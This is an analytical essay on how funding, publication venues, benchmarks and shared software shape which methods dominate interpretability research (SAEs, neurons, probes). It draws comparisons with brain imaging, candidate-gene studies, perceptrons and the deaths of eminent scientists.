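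The same author list shows a third arrangement. Jesse Hoogland was at Timaeus, which studies how a network's structure develops during training, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician with related interests, was at the University of Melbourne. A small organisation founded around one idea doesn't have to defend that idea against SAEs internally, but it does have to keep finding funders.

These cases leave out methods whose funding ran out, which are much harder to find because their researchers stopped publishing. The surviving methods therefore don't show that a good method can always find support.

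The survivors also depend on fewer sources of money than their number suggests. Sharkey's group, Geiger's recent work and Cammarata's neuron studies are all connected to Goodfire. If the company had accepted OpenAI's reported offer, OpenAI would have gained a large influence over the future of all three. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, was among its investors in 2026.

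## Publication venues, benchmarks and shared software

A researcher who finds money for an unfashionable method still needs other people to look at the results. Whether they do depends partly on where the researcher publishes, whether the method can outperform others on an accepted benchmark, and how much work it takes to try the method.

### Where interpretability researchers publish

Distill was an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. It published *Feature Visualization* and the Circuits thread, a series on InceptionV1 that began with *Zoom In*. Volunteer editors chose the articles with help from outside reviewers. By the estimates in Distill's submission guide, the two stages of review take five weeks to four months in total. But a Distill author, writing about *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), advised others to allow about twice as long for writing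 and review as for a conference paper.

Distill was unusual in publishing criticism alongside its articles. It released reviews with each article, and if a reader raised a serious problem that the author left unanswered, the editors could show it in the margin. The Circuits thread had looser rules. Existing contributors decided what else to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The editors invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, but the thread's index at Distill lists nine articles and no separate commentaries. Distill therefore seems to have published the interpretations of the cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit, which Cammarata now rejects, without an outside expert's objections beside them.

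Distill (2018) reported that mentoring authors could take an editor 20 to 80 hours per article, and the journal had published only 12 papers by then. Critics complained that too many articles came from its editors. When Distill (2021) announced that it was stopping, the team, which included Olah and Cammarata, no longer believed that publishing unusual work in a journal would win it academic credit. The editors thought that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that journal publication did not sway conservative ones. This is only their impression, but it is a reason not to expect too much from a new venue.

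They recommended self-publication instead, and Olah's team at Anthropic has published its research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, since December 2021. Anthropic decides what appears there. Olah says the company weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. The site has no deadlines and carries short notes as well as long papers. The notes include 15 "Circuits Updates" published between January 2024 and November 2025. In the September 2025 update, the team asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, which may be hard because the team is one of the most prominent in the field.

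Some of these papers include comments from outsiders. Elhage and colleagues invited comments on their toy models of superposition from researchers who had already discussed the work with them. A researcher from Redwood Research had repeated many of the experiments and found that some results changed a lot with the activation function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a small case exactly and found a type of solution the paper had missed. Both comments were useful, but authors are unlikely to invite their harshest critics to comment.

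Anyone can submit a post to the forum LessWrong, although moderators screen newcomers and readers' votes affect a post's visibility. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, limits posting to members. Posts appear almost at once, with comments directly below. Marks and Nanda argued about DeepMind's negative results in those comments. Forum users can also test new work quickly. In October 2024, Anthropic published a note on crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that can read several layers at once. LessWrong's list of posts on *Transformer Circuits* includes an open-source replication dated 27 October.

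Peer-reviewed conferences take months to decide on a paper. AAAI took submissions for its AI alignment track until 1 August 2025 and announced decisions on 8 November, 14 weeks later. At NeurIPS 2026 the wait was 20 weeks, according to dates in the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*. Authors often post a preprint first so that others can read the work in the meantime. A conference guarantees that somebody will read a paper by an unknown group, and the reviewers often don't know who wrote it. The journal TMLR tells its reviewers not to search for the authors' names. Anonymity helps less when a paper is about the internals of Claude, because reviewers can guess that it came from Anthropic.

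Workshops accept less finished work. BlackboxNLP, which began in 2018, is for research on how language models and similar systems work internally. Mechanistic interpretability researchers held a workshop at ICML in 2024, and another was scheduled for 2026. A 2026 ICML workshop on a different subject had about five weeks between its deadlines for submissions and final versions. Much of the criticism at workshops happens in conversation, so later readers never see it.

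Few venues are dedicated to negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP has run since 2020. In 2026 the new Alignment Journal announced that it wanted more negative results, including refutations of published work. But its editors reject benchmark papers without review, and they do the same with interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would probably have rejected AxBench, and DeepMind's team would probably have had to add a theoretical argument to its negative results on SAEs. The journal does plan to publish some criticism alongside the work. According to *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, reviewers can sign an abstract of their own, which could warn readers about problems such as missing code.

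| Venue | Who selects | Speed | Criticism beside the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill | Editors, with outside reviewers | Months | Public reviews, and sometimes notes in the margin |
| Transformer Circuits | Anthropic | No fixed schedule | Invited comments on some papers |
| LessWrong and Alignment Forum | Moderators, then readers' votes | Almost immediate | Comments below each post |
| NeurIPS and AAAI | Reviewers and conference chairs | 14 to 20 weeks in recent examples | Not in the paper itself |
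| BlackboxNLP and mechanistic workshops | Organisers and reviewers | Usually weeks | Mostly spoken |
| Alignment Journal | Editors and reviewers | Rolling submissions | Planned reviewers' abstract |

A venue's format also affects what counts as good evidence. Distill and Transformer Circuits could publish interactive diagrams, which let readers browse hundreds of neurons or features. Conference papers are limited to a few pages, which favours results that fit in a chart or table.

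### The split between two communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models separately. The older one grew out of natural language processing (NLP). Its members published at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and met at BlackboxNLP. The mechanistic community started with image networks and turned to language in 2021. It attracted people from outside NLP, many of them worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat channels, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought it would advance dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed, and mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

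The split hid some known criticisms. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones, and they designed better baselines in response. Heap and colleagues reported a related problem with SAEs in 2025. Newcomers could easily miss the earlier research because the reading lists in popular tutorials often began in 2021 or 2022. NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one paper had left out about five years of relevant work, including better baselines.

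Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the mechanistic community's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into models' behaviour. Even if they did, better baselines would still have been useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe have roots in the older community, and much of their evidence about the clash consists of social media posts, which are better evidence of annoyance than of how much work was duplicated. The split also can't fully explain why SAE researchers were slow to run careful randomization tests, because the mechanistic community had its own warning in the 2018 tests of saliency maps.

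The split probably did the field more harm than good, although it may have helped preserve alternative methods. In Zollman's model, limited contact can keep a group from abandoning a good method too soon. NLP researchers continued to work on probes, and they used ideas from linguistics and formal language theory that were rare in mechanistic work. Potts's group, which built AxBench, comes from this older tradition and had already helped to develop causal abstraction. But these researchers had their own jobs, students and questions, so they would probably have kept their methods even if they had read every forum post. Mechanistic researchers could also have read the probing literature without giving anything up.

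The communities have since grown closer, partly for practical reasons. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to pay for it, so many NLP researchers adopted the label. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and ACL has dropped a restriction on preprints that had discouraged some of them. Both criticism and fashions should now spread faster between the communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic researchers often take up whatever Anthropic has worked on, and cite the rush of SAE papers after October 2023 as an example.

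### The argument over benchmarks

A benchmark tests methods on the same task and scores them the same way, so an unknown researcher's method can be compared directly with a famous laboratory's. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field is ready for benchmarks.

In their March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue for caution about relying on summary numbers. They say young sciences usually begin with things people can see, such as cells under a microscope, and learn what to count later. A single number also hides most of what it summarises. They illustrate this with a famous set of four graphs that have the same averages, spread and correlation, although one is a rough line and another a smooth curve. Interpretability researchers don't agree on whether "features" are the right things to look for, so they may be measuring the wrong thing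 precisely. Olah and Jermyn's own team once changed how it trained dictionaries and got promising summary statistics, but when the researchers looked at the features, they realised the statistics were misleading.

Olah and Jermyn would rather trust a pattern that is too complex to be noise and can only have come from the network. They accept that some saliency maps fail this test, because the pattern may come from the photograph. Heap and colleagues' results on random networks raise the same difficulty for SAEs. Olah and Jermyn also admit that people can easily fool themselves with qualitative work. Their essay is about metrics, but a benchmark ranks methods by a metric, so their objection applies to benchmarks too.

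Potts has some sympathy with this view, but thinks it makes it harder for new ideas to get attention. If an odd method does well on a benchmark, people have a reason to look at it. Without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a program more than 30 years after it began, and he worries that interpretability could also stay in an exploratory phase for decades. Potts admits to some resentment, because his group usually gets noticed only when it does well on a benchmark.

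Two past cases give him some support. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a speech recognition contest that DARPA held in 1987. Its organisers scored programs by how many words they transcribed correctly from recordings they had not encountered before. Linguists had dismissed one entrant's statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it narrowly beat a system built on hand-written rules. In 1988, with five more teams invited, it won decisively. Andrew Gordon Wilson similarly recalls, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), that neural networks carried a stigma and that people began to change their minds only after striking results on a benchmark they understood.

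However, Koch and Peterson also blame benchmarks for what they call a monoculture. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as one from 1989, but graphics chips made it possible to train a much larger version. Research on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, while work on other kinds of machine learning stayed roughly level and so became a much smaller share of the field. If a paper has to beat the best score, the safest career move is to make a small change to the method that holds it. Larger networks kept scoring better, which favoured companies with the most data and computing power, while explainability, simplicity and low energy use counted for little.

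Benchmarks don't always seem to produce a monoculture. Machine learning researchers used them throughout the 1990s and 2000s while decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian methods all flourished. Computers were too slow for any of these methods to dominate, and journals and theorists also cared about how much data and computing a method needed. The danger seems greatest when one score matters far more than everything else and the largest organisations can raise theirs by spending more. The monoculture was also extremely productive, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

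Potts shares the worry that researchers will just keep improving old ideas, and he proposes making new benchmarks often. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could afford a new variant every week. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) points out that a method's rank can depend more on the choice of test set than on the method itself, and a variety of benchmarks would also help with that.

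The harder problem is that interpretability often lacks correct answers, whereas anyone can check a speech recognition transcript. Nobody knows for certain what procedure a normally trained model has learned. Researchers can force a model to learn a known procedure, but that model may not resemble the ones people care about. So Olah and Jermyn are right that no single score should settle which method is best, but this doesn't justify skipping comparisons on tasks that do have answers.

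### What a new method can prove

SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, evaluates an SAE with eight tests. Among other things, these measure how well it reconstructs activations, whether a few of its features can detect a concept, and whether removing features makes a model lose chosen knowledge. The team found that SAEs with better sparsity and reconstruction scores did not reliably do better on the practical tests. A student with a new SAE design could use SAEBench to show that it beats designs from the large laboratories, but methods that don't produce a dictionary of features would be hard to evaluate with it.

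AxBench is open to more kinds of method because it accepts anything that can score a text for a concept or change a model's output. Prompting and fine-tuning could therefore be compared with SAEs. But prompting did best on the steering test, and it doesn't reveal how a network works. A high score on AxBench shows that a method is useful for detection or steering, and Olah and Jermyn could reasonably say that this is different from understanding the network.

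The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to testing explanations. On one of its two tracks, methods compete to find the circuit responsible for a task. MIB uses a faithfulness score f like the one Arora and colleagues used for circuits of neurons, but adds it up over circuits of every size k, from none of the network to all of it:

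performance = ∫ f(k) dk

distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

High performance means small circuits can already do the task. Low distance means the circuits behave like the whole network, doing neither much worse nor much better. Using many sizes stops researchers from reporting only the size at which their method looks best. MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so there is a right answer for that model.

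On the other track, methods compete to find where a network stores an intermediate result, such as the 1 that people carry when adding. Researchers check each answer by swapping activations between inputs, as in causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues had earlier developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap:

b_new = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the activation vector from the run being changed, and s is the one from the other run. The rows of R are learned orthogonal unit vectors, and the intervention changes b only along these directions. DAS did best on this track. SAE features did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector, which need no dictionary.

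People with a stake in the outcome designed all three benchmarks. SAE researchers built SAEBench, the AxBench team entered its own ReFT-r1 method, and Geiger worked on both DAS and MIB. Other researchers can check the results, so these ties aren't a reason to dismiss them.

Defenders of a method can also use a benchmark to answer criticism, as Jørgensen and Hansen did when they used AxBench's scoring to argue that it had underrated SAEs. It is less clear whether a good score wins a method followers. The AxBench results helped persuade DeepMind's team to put SAEs aside, but ReFT-r1, which scored well, did not become one of the best-known successors to SAEs. MIB may do more to help unknown groups, because BlackboxNLP based an open competition on it in 2025. MIB's authors include Belinkov and Wiegreffe, so it also connects the two communities.

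### Shared software and released models

Trying a method is much easier if somebody else has written the code. Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 to let researchers read and change activations in open language models. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, does the routine work of training and loading SAEs. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a neuron or feature, see the text that activates it and test it on their own text. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

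Few university groups could have made Gemma Scope themselves. Its developers reported using more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, and saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 20 million gigabytes. Potts worked out what it would cost to repeat the training. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and he assumed a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its maximum speed:

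0.2 × 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² operations

6.3 × 10²² / 10¹⁴ = 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 175,000 hours

At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, this comes to between $210,000 and $350,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing them. It may also be too low because Potts assumed less precise, and therefore faster, arithmetic than the developers probably used. Thousands of small probes would cost less than one large SAE. Potts argues that the expense of training an SAE undermines the idea that SAEs allow free exploration, since anyone who changes the design has to train again.

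The release spared other people this expense, but only if they were willing to use the SAEs and models DeepMind had chosen. It gave them a reason to study Gemma 2 and to treat a feature in a ready-made dictionary as the thing to explain. In Fujimura's account, a standard package can attract researchers in this way. Some of the same people also worked on more than one of the tools. Bloom, Nanda and Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, all co-authored SAEBench.

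Ease of entry can't fully explain why researchers chose SAEs over neurons, though. Any open model already contains neurons, and Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a place to collect descriptions of them. A newcomer in 2024 could have studied neurons without training or downloading an SAE. The belief that neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be interpretable must have mattered too.

Publicly released SAEs also made the method easier to criticise. AxBench and the 113-task probing study both used Gemma Scope, so neither required expensive SAE training. Using DeepMind's SAEs also ruled out the accusation that bad ones had been trained to make the method look worse. If DeepMind had kept the collection private, SAEs might have stayed in favour for longer.

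Several of the tools now serve more than one method.

| Tool | Methods it can serve |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neurons, probes, steering, activation swapping and SAEs |
| SAELens | SAEs and transcoders |
| Neuronpedia | Neurons, SAE features, transcoders and attribution graphs |
| Gemma Scope | Mainly SAEs, with a large set of transcoders in its successor, Gemma Scope 2 |

TransformerLens restricts researchers' choice of method the least, because almost every method needs access to activations. SAELens and Gemma Scope have expanded beyond SAEs only to a close relative, and neither helps much with studying weights. Neuronpedia has changed the most. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss a project on the site in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode replicated and extended work on attribution graphs. Five organisations working on one method could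 be the start of herding on that method, but they were also checking a result that Anthropic had published on its own website.

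## How other sciences left a dominant method

Interpretability is too young for its own history to show what usually displaces a popular method. Four cases from other sciences have longer records, and each involves a different cause of change.

| Field | What was dominant | What helped to end it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | Brain maps without correction for the number of tests | A vivid demonstration of a known error | Lenient versions of the corrections |
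| Genetics of depression | Studies of a few chosen genes | A better substitute, with enforced standards | Many studies of chosen genes |
| Artificial intelligence | Programs based on symbols and rules, after early neural networks lost support | A better substitute, built on work done outside the mainstream | Symbolic methods for some tasks |
| Life sciences | Small fields led by one eminent scientist | A change of leaders and gatekeepers | Control by the leader's collaborators in some fields |

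### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in small blocks called voxels. A scan can contain 130,000 of them, and researchers usually test each one separately. At the common threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 voxels would pass by chance even if there were no real effect.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance. The team then applied two standard corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxel passed either correction, even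 when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

In the journal article of the same name, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how often researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Of 490 fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008, 143 (29%) lacked these corrections, as did 33 of 42 posters at one conference session. Every major software package already included the corrections.

The salmon study made a statistical argument that was already known. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, write that brain imagers had recognised the problem since at least 1992. They also describe a study from the 1990s in which Miller looked for differences in brain activity between true and false memories. At a conference, he learned that he needed to correct for multiple tests. None of his results survived the correction, and he never published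 the study. Another group published uncorrected results on the same question in a major journal, and others tried for years to extend them. An information cascade can continue when evidence like Miller's stays private.

A second criticism concerned the size of the reported effects. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed correlations between brain activity and personality that seemed too high to be possible. Measurement error limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

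observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (2009) estimated reliabilities of at most about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI measures. At those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would give an expected correlation of about 0.75. One well-known study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and distress at being rejected.

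Vul and colleagues found 55 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and personal traits, and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had searched the brain for voxels that correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. This method can produce high correlations from noise. In a study of ten people, a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.7 to pass a threshold of p < 0.01, so the average among the voxels that pass must also be above that level. Researchers can avoid the problem by using half the data to choose voxels and the other half to measure the correlation.

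Two specialists, Nichols and Poline (2009), called the criticism overstated in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* and said its main points were already familiar. In *Voodoo and circularity errors*, Vul and Pashler (2012) had the impression that the biased calculation had become rare in new work. But they knew of only one reanalysis of old data, although most of the data still existed. This may be because researchers gain little from correcting their own published findings.

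Several surveys give an idea of how fMRI researchers changed their approach to correcting for multiple comparisons, the problem illustrated by the dead salmon study. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined papers from 2017 and compared them with three earlier surveys.

| Publication years | Papers surveyed | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
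| 2008 | 490 in five journals | 29% |
| 2007–2012 | 241 | 41% |
| 2010–2011 | 100 clinical studies in six journals | 19% |
| 2010–2011 | 814 in seven leading journals | 6% |
| 2017 | 388 in 125 journals | 4.4% |

The samples differ too much to give a precise trend, as the two figures for 2010–2011 show. But the 2017 survey covered a wide range of journals and found the lowest rate, so the rate probably did fall. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* reports that the salmon team thought it had fallen to 10% by 2012. Nobody can say how much the salmon study contributed, since Vul's criticism came out in the same year and correction was already common.

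Researchers could also adopt a correction but apply it leniently. Many fMRI studies pick out voxels that pass an initial threshold, then test whether they form unusually large clusters. A lenient initial threshold can produce far too many false positives. Yeung found that 53% of the studies using this approach had set a lenient threshold or not reported one, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey. Among SPM users, 71% met the recommended standard of 0.001, but only 23% of FSL users did, and FSL's default setting was 0.01. Two journals had issued guidelines in 2016, but Yeung collected his papers in July 2017, too soon to judge the guidelines' effect.

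Some researchers also justified their statistical thresholds by citing Lieberman and Cunningham (2009), who argued for leniency because they thought brain imagers worried too much about false positives. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found that 152 of 225 papers did this. Only 30 of the 152 used the thresholds the pair recommended, and none matched both of the scan settings assumed in their simulation.

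Brain imagers kept using fMRI but changed how they analysed it, much as saliency researchers after 2018 mostly kept their maps and added tests. A vivid demonstration of an error seems to work best when people can fix the error without giving up their method. This limits the value of such demonstrations for interpretability, because no simple correction solves the problem of incompatible explanations that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes.

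The difference between SPM and FSL is more encouraging, because defaults are easy to change. If a package such as SAELens trained a second SAE on a randomized copy of the model unless the user declined, many more papers would probably report that comparison. The second SAE would roughly double the cost of training, so people with little money might turn it off.

### Candidate genes

In the 1990s, geneticists could afford to examine only a few places in each person's DNA, so they picked candidate genes that seemed biologically relevant. For depression, an obvious choice was a gene that helps transport serotonin, a chemical messenger that many antidepressants affect. One variable stretch of this gene appeared in 38% of the candidate gene studies of depression counted in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019).

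Early studies reported promising associations, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation. They reported that one version of the serotonin transporter gene made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events, so a study that ignored stress could miss the effect. By 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations, and many researchers had moved from testing genes alone to testing the same genes in combination with life events. This let them keep studying the candidate genes despite the failed replications, and also gave them many more combinations to try.

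The studies were far too small. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of gene–environment combinations from 2000 to 2009, with a median of 345 people. In a later genome-wide study of depression, the strongest single variant raised the odds by only about 4%. A study would need about 34,100 people to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time. With 345 people, it would detect the effect about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected for a variant with no effect. Yet 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. Among new claims, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempted replications.

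*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, describes a literature search that returned more than 1,500 articles. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed with each other.

Genome-wide association studies replaced the guess about which genes matter with a search through all the common variants. Cheap DNA chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants at once made this possible in the 2000s. With so many tests, researchers needed a much stricter threshold. They treated the genome as about a million independent tests:

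0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

A threshold that strict requires very large samples, so groups that had competed began to pool their data. In 2013 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared about 9,200 people with depression and 9,500 without, and still found no variant that met the threshold. In 2018, with about 480,000 people, it found variants that did in 44 regions of the genome. If funders had judged the new method by its first large result on depression, they might have dropped it.

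In 2012 the editor of *Behavior Genetics*, John Hewitt, announced that the journal would normally consider new candidate gene findings only if the study was large enough, corrected for all its tests and included a replication. It would also consider well-designed replications of earlier claims. This policy made surprising results from small studies harder to publish there and gave researchers a reason to check earlier findings, but other journals could still accept the papers it rejected.

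Border and colleagues then tested the old hypotheses about the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, using data on 621,214 people. For 16 of the genes, they could identify one variant that most studies had focused on. They tested each of these variants against several measures of depression, alone and in combination with trauma or poverty. They set the significance threshold at 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which is some 60,000 times more lenient than the genome-wide standard.

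One variant passed, but its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. No combination of a variant with trauma or poverty passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One gene, DRD2, was associated with depression in one of the two main datasets but not the other.

Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression and stress poorly. Border and colleagues tested this argument with simulations and found that, even if half the diagnoses and half the trauma records had been random, their study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find. Their data also showed the expected effect of trauma, with people who had suffered childhood abuse having about 1.7 times the odds of depression.

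Many researchers kept studying candidate genes after better evidence arrived and genome-wide studies became the standard way to find genes for complex traits. Border and colleagues found that the candidate-gene approach had not become less popular more than a decade after genome-wide studies became practical. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, still covers this kind of work but warns that a single common variant is unlikely to have a large, repeatable effect. Counts of interpretability papers show a similar pattern, with new methods growing faster than saliency maps but not replacing them.

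Genome-wide association studies succeeded partly because geneticists agreed on a test of success, which was that a variant associated with depression in one sample should also be associated with it in a new one. Border and colleagues applied this test to the genome-wide results too. Three of the 16 strongest regions in one dataset passed in the other, within the range of two to seven that they expected from the sample size. Interpretability researchers can repeat each other's detection and steering results in the same way. But they can't use a larger sample to determine whether a feature is the right unit for explaining a network, so pooling data would help more with practical comparisons than with the argument over neurons and features.

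### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In a typical version, fixed detectors responded to parts of an image and sent their outputs to a unit that learned a weight for each. The unit output "yes" if the weighted sum exceeded a threshold and "no" otherwise.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. A simple example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the unit should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It would need weights such that

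0 ≤ t, so that it answers no when both inputs are 0

w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that it answers yes when either input alone is 1

Adding the last two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so the unit also answers yes when both inputs are 1, where the correct answer is no. No choice of weights can therefore solve the problem. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd number of black squares only if at least one of its detectors takes the whole image as input.

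One extra unit solves the small example. Let h be 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The network then answers yes if

x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5

Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers could do this, but had no good general way to train them. Each unit was either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually left the answer the same, and researchers could not tell which changes would improve it. Minsky and Papert also suspected that networks with more layers would disappoint, but their theorems applied to the simpler machines. They called their suspicion an "intuitive judgment" and presented it as a question for further research.

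The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, used interviews with participants and published sources to study how people came to read the book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. He found that researchers had begun to leave the field before the book came out in 1969, although the book is usually blamed for killing it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had failed to find a way to train several layers and moved into signal processing, while a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge with explicit symbols and rules. Symbolic AI also had generous support from the agency now called DARPA. The book gave people a respectable reason for a choice that many had already made, and reading it as proof against neural networks in general helped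 to justify the dominance of symbolic AI.

Research on neural networks continued in other disciplines. Stephen Grossberg in the United States developed mathematical theories of how networks of brain cells learn, the psychologist James Anderson modelled memory, and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland studied networks that organise themselves. They didn't have to persuade AI researchers that neural networks were the best route to intelligent machines, because they could justify their work as research on the brain, memory or engineering.

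In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with extra layers to form useful internal representations. They replaced the on-off units with smooth ones, so any small change to a weight slightly changed the output. The method works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change. Paul Werbos had described much the same idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it attracted little attention at the time. Faster computers and disappointment with symbolic AI also helped neural networks recover.

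This is the closest parallel to how interpretability researchers have treated neurons. In both cases, people met a real difficulty, drew a broader conclusion than the evidence supported, and returned when better tools became available. Something similar may be happening with SAEs, which some people have rejected entirely.

The parallel has limits. Neural networks needed a new training method and much faster computers, so leaving the field in 1965 may have been a sensible choice for the next decade. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, got better results for neurons by changing the method in ways that researchers could have tried earlier. Seventeen years also passed between *Perceptrons* and the 1986 paper, compared with about three between the first SAE reports on language models and Cammarata's essay on neurons. A minority method in interpretability may need funding for only a few years.

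### Deaths of eminent scientists

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They started with 12,935 elite life scientists and identified 452 who died while still active in research.

They divided the scientists' work into small fields by using PubMed's software for finding articles with similar words and subject labels. This let them identify a field without relying on who cited or worked with whom. They then compared fields that lost a star with similar fields whose star remained alive:

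effect = (change in fields that lost a star) − (change in similar fields that didn't)

The second term removes changes that would have happened anyway, as long as the two groups of fields would otherwise have followed similar paths. A scientist's death is much easier to interpret than a voluntary change of subject because it usually has little to do with whether the field's ideas are about to fail.

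After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field. Articles by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6% on average, which offset the collaborators' decline within about five years. The additional articles were especially likely to become highly cited. They also drew on different earlier research and cited the star's work less, so the newcomers did more than continue the star's research programme.

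Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the stars held positions at journals or on grant committees when they died, so stars blocking their rivals could not explain the result. They suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Gatekeeping seemed to matter more after a star's death. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators held influential positions, or when people in the field were closely connected.

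The result doesn't show that eminent scientists are bad for their fields. A star may do a great deal to create a field before discouraging others from entering it, and the study can't determine whether society would benefit if stars left earlier. The 8.6% increase is also modest, so most of the people who might have brought in new ideas evidently didn't enter the field.

Leaders in interpretability can move away from a method and stay in the field. When Google DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority, its members remained prominent and recommended other work, so newcomers still had leaders to follow. Outsiders such as the AxBench team had also challenged SAEs while the leading laboratories were still committed to them. Reluctance to challenge leaders can therefore explain only part of what happened. Still, the study's finding about collaborators is a reason to watch who reviews papers and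 awards grants after a leading group changes its mind.

### Small field, few employers and changing models

Thousands of universities and hospitals employ geneticists and brain imagers, so no single organisation could end candidate gene research by changing its research plans. In interpretability, one or two companies can shift a large share of the jobs to a different method. Bad methods may therefore disappear faster than they did in genetics, but so may promising ones. The perceptron case is the better warning for interpretability, because AI had few large funders in the 1960s and researchers working on an unpopular method had to find support in other disciplines.

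Interpretability is a small field, so a few laboratories could agree on a standard comparison within months, whereas brain imaging had hundreds of groups publishing in more than a hundred journals. But the people who would write the standard also have their own methods to defend, and there are fewer disinterested specialists to consult.

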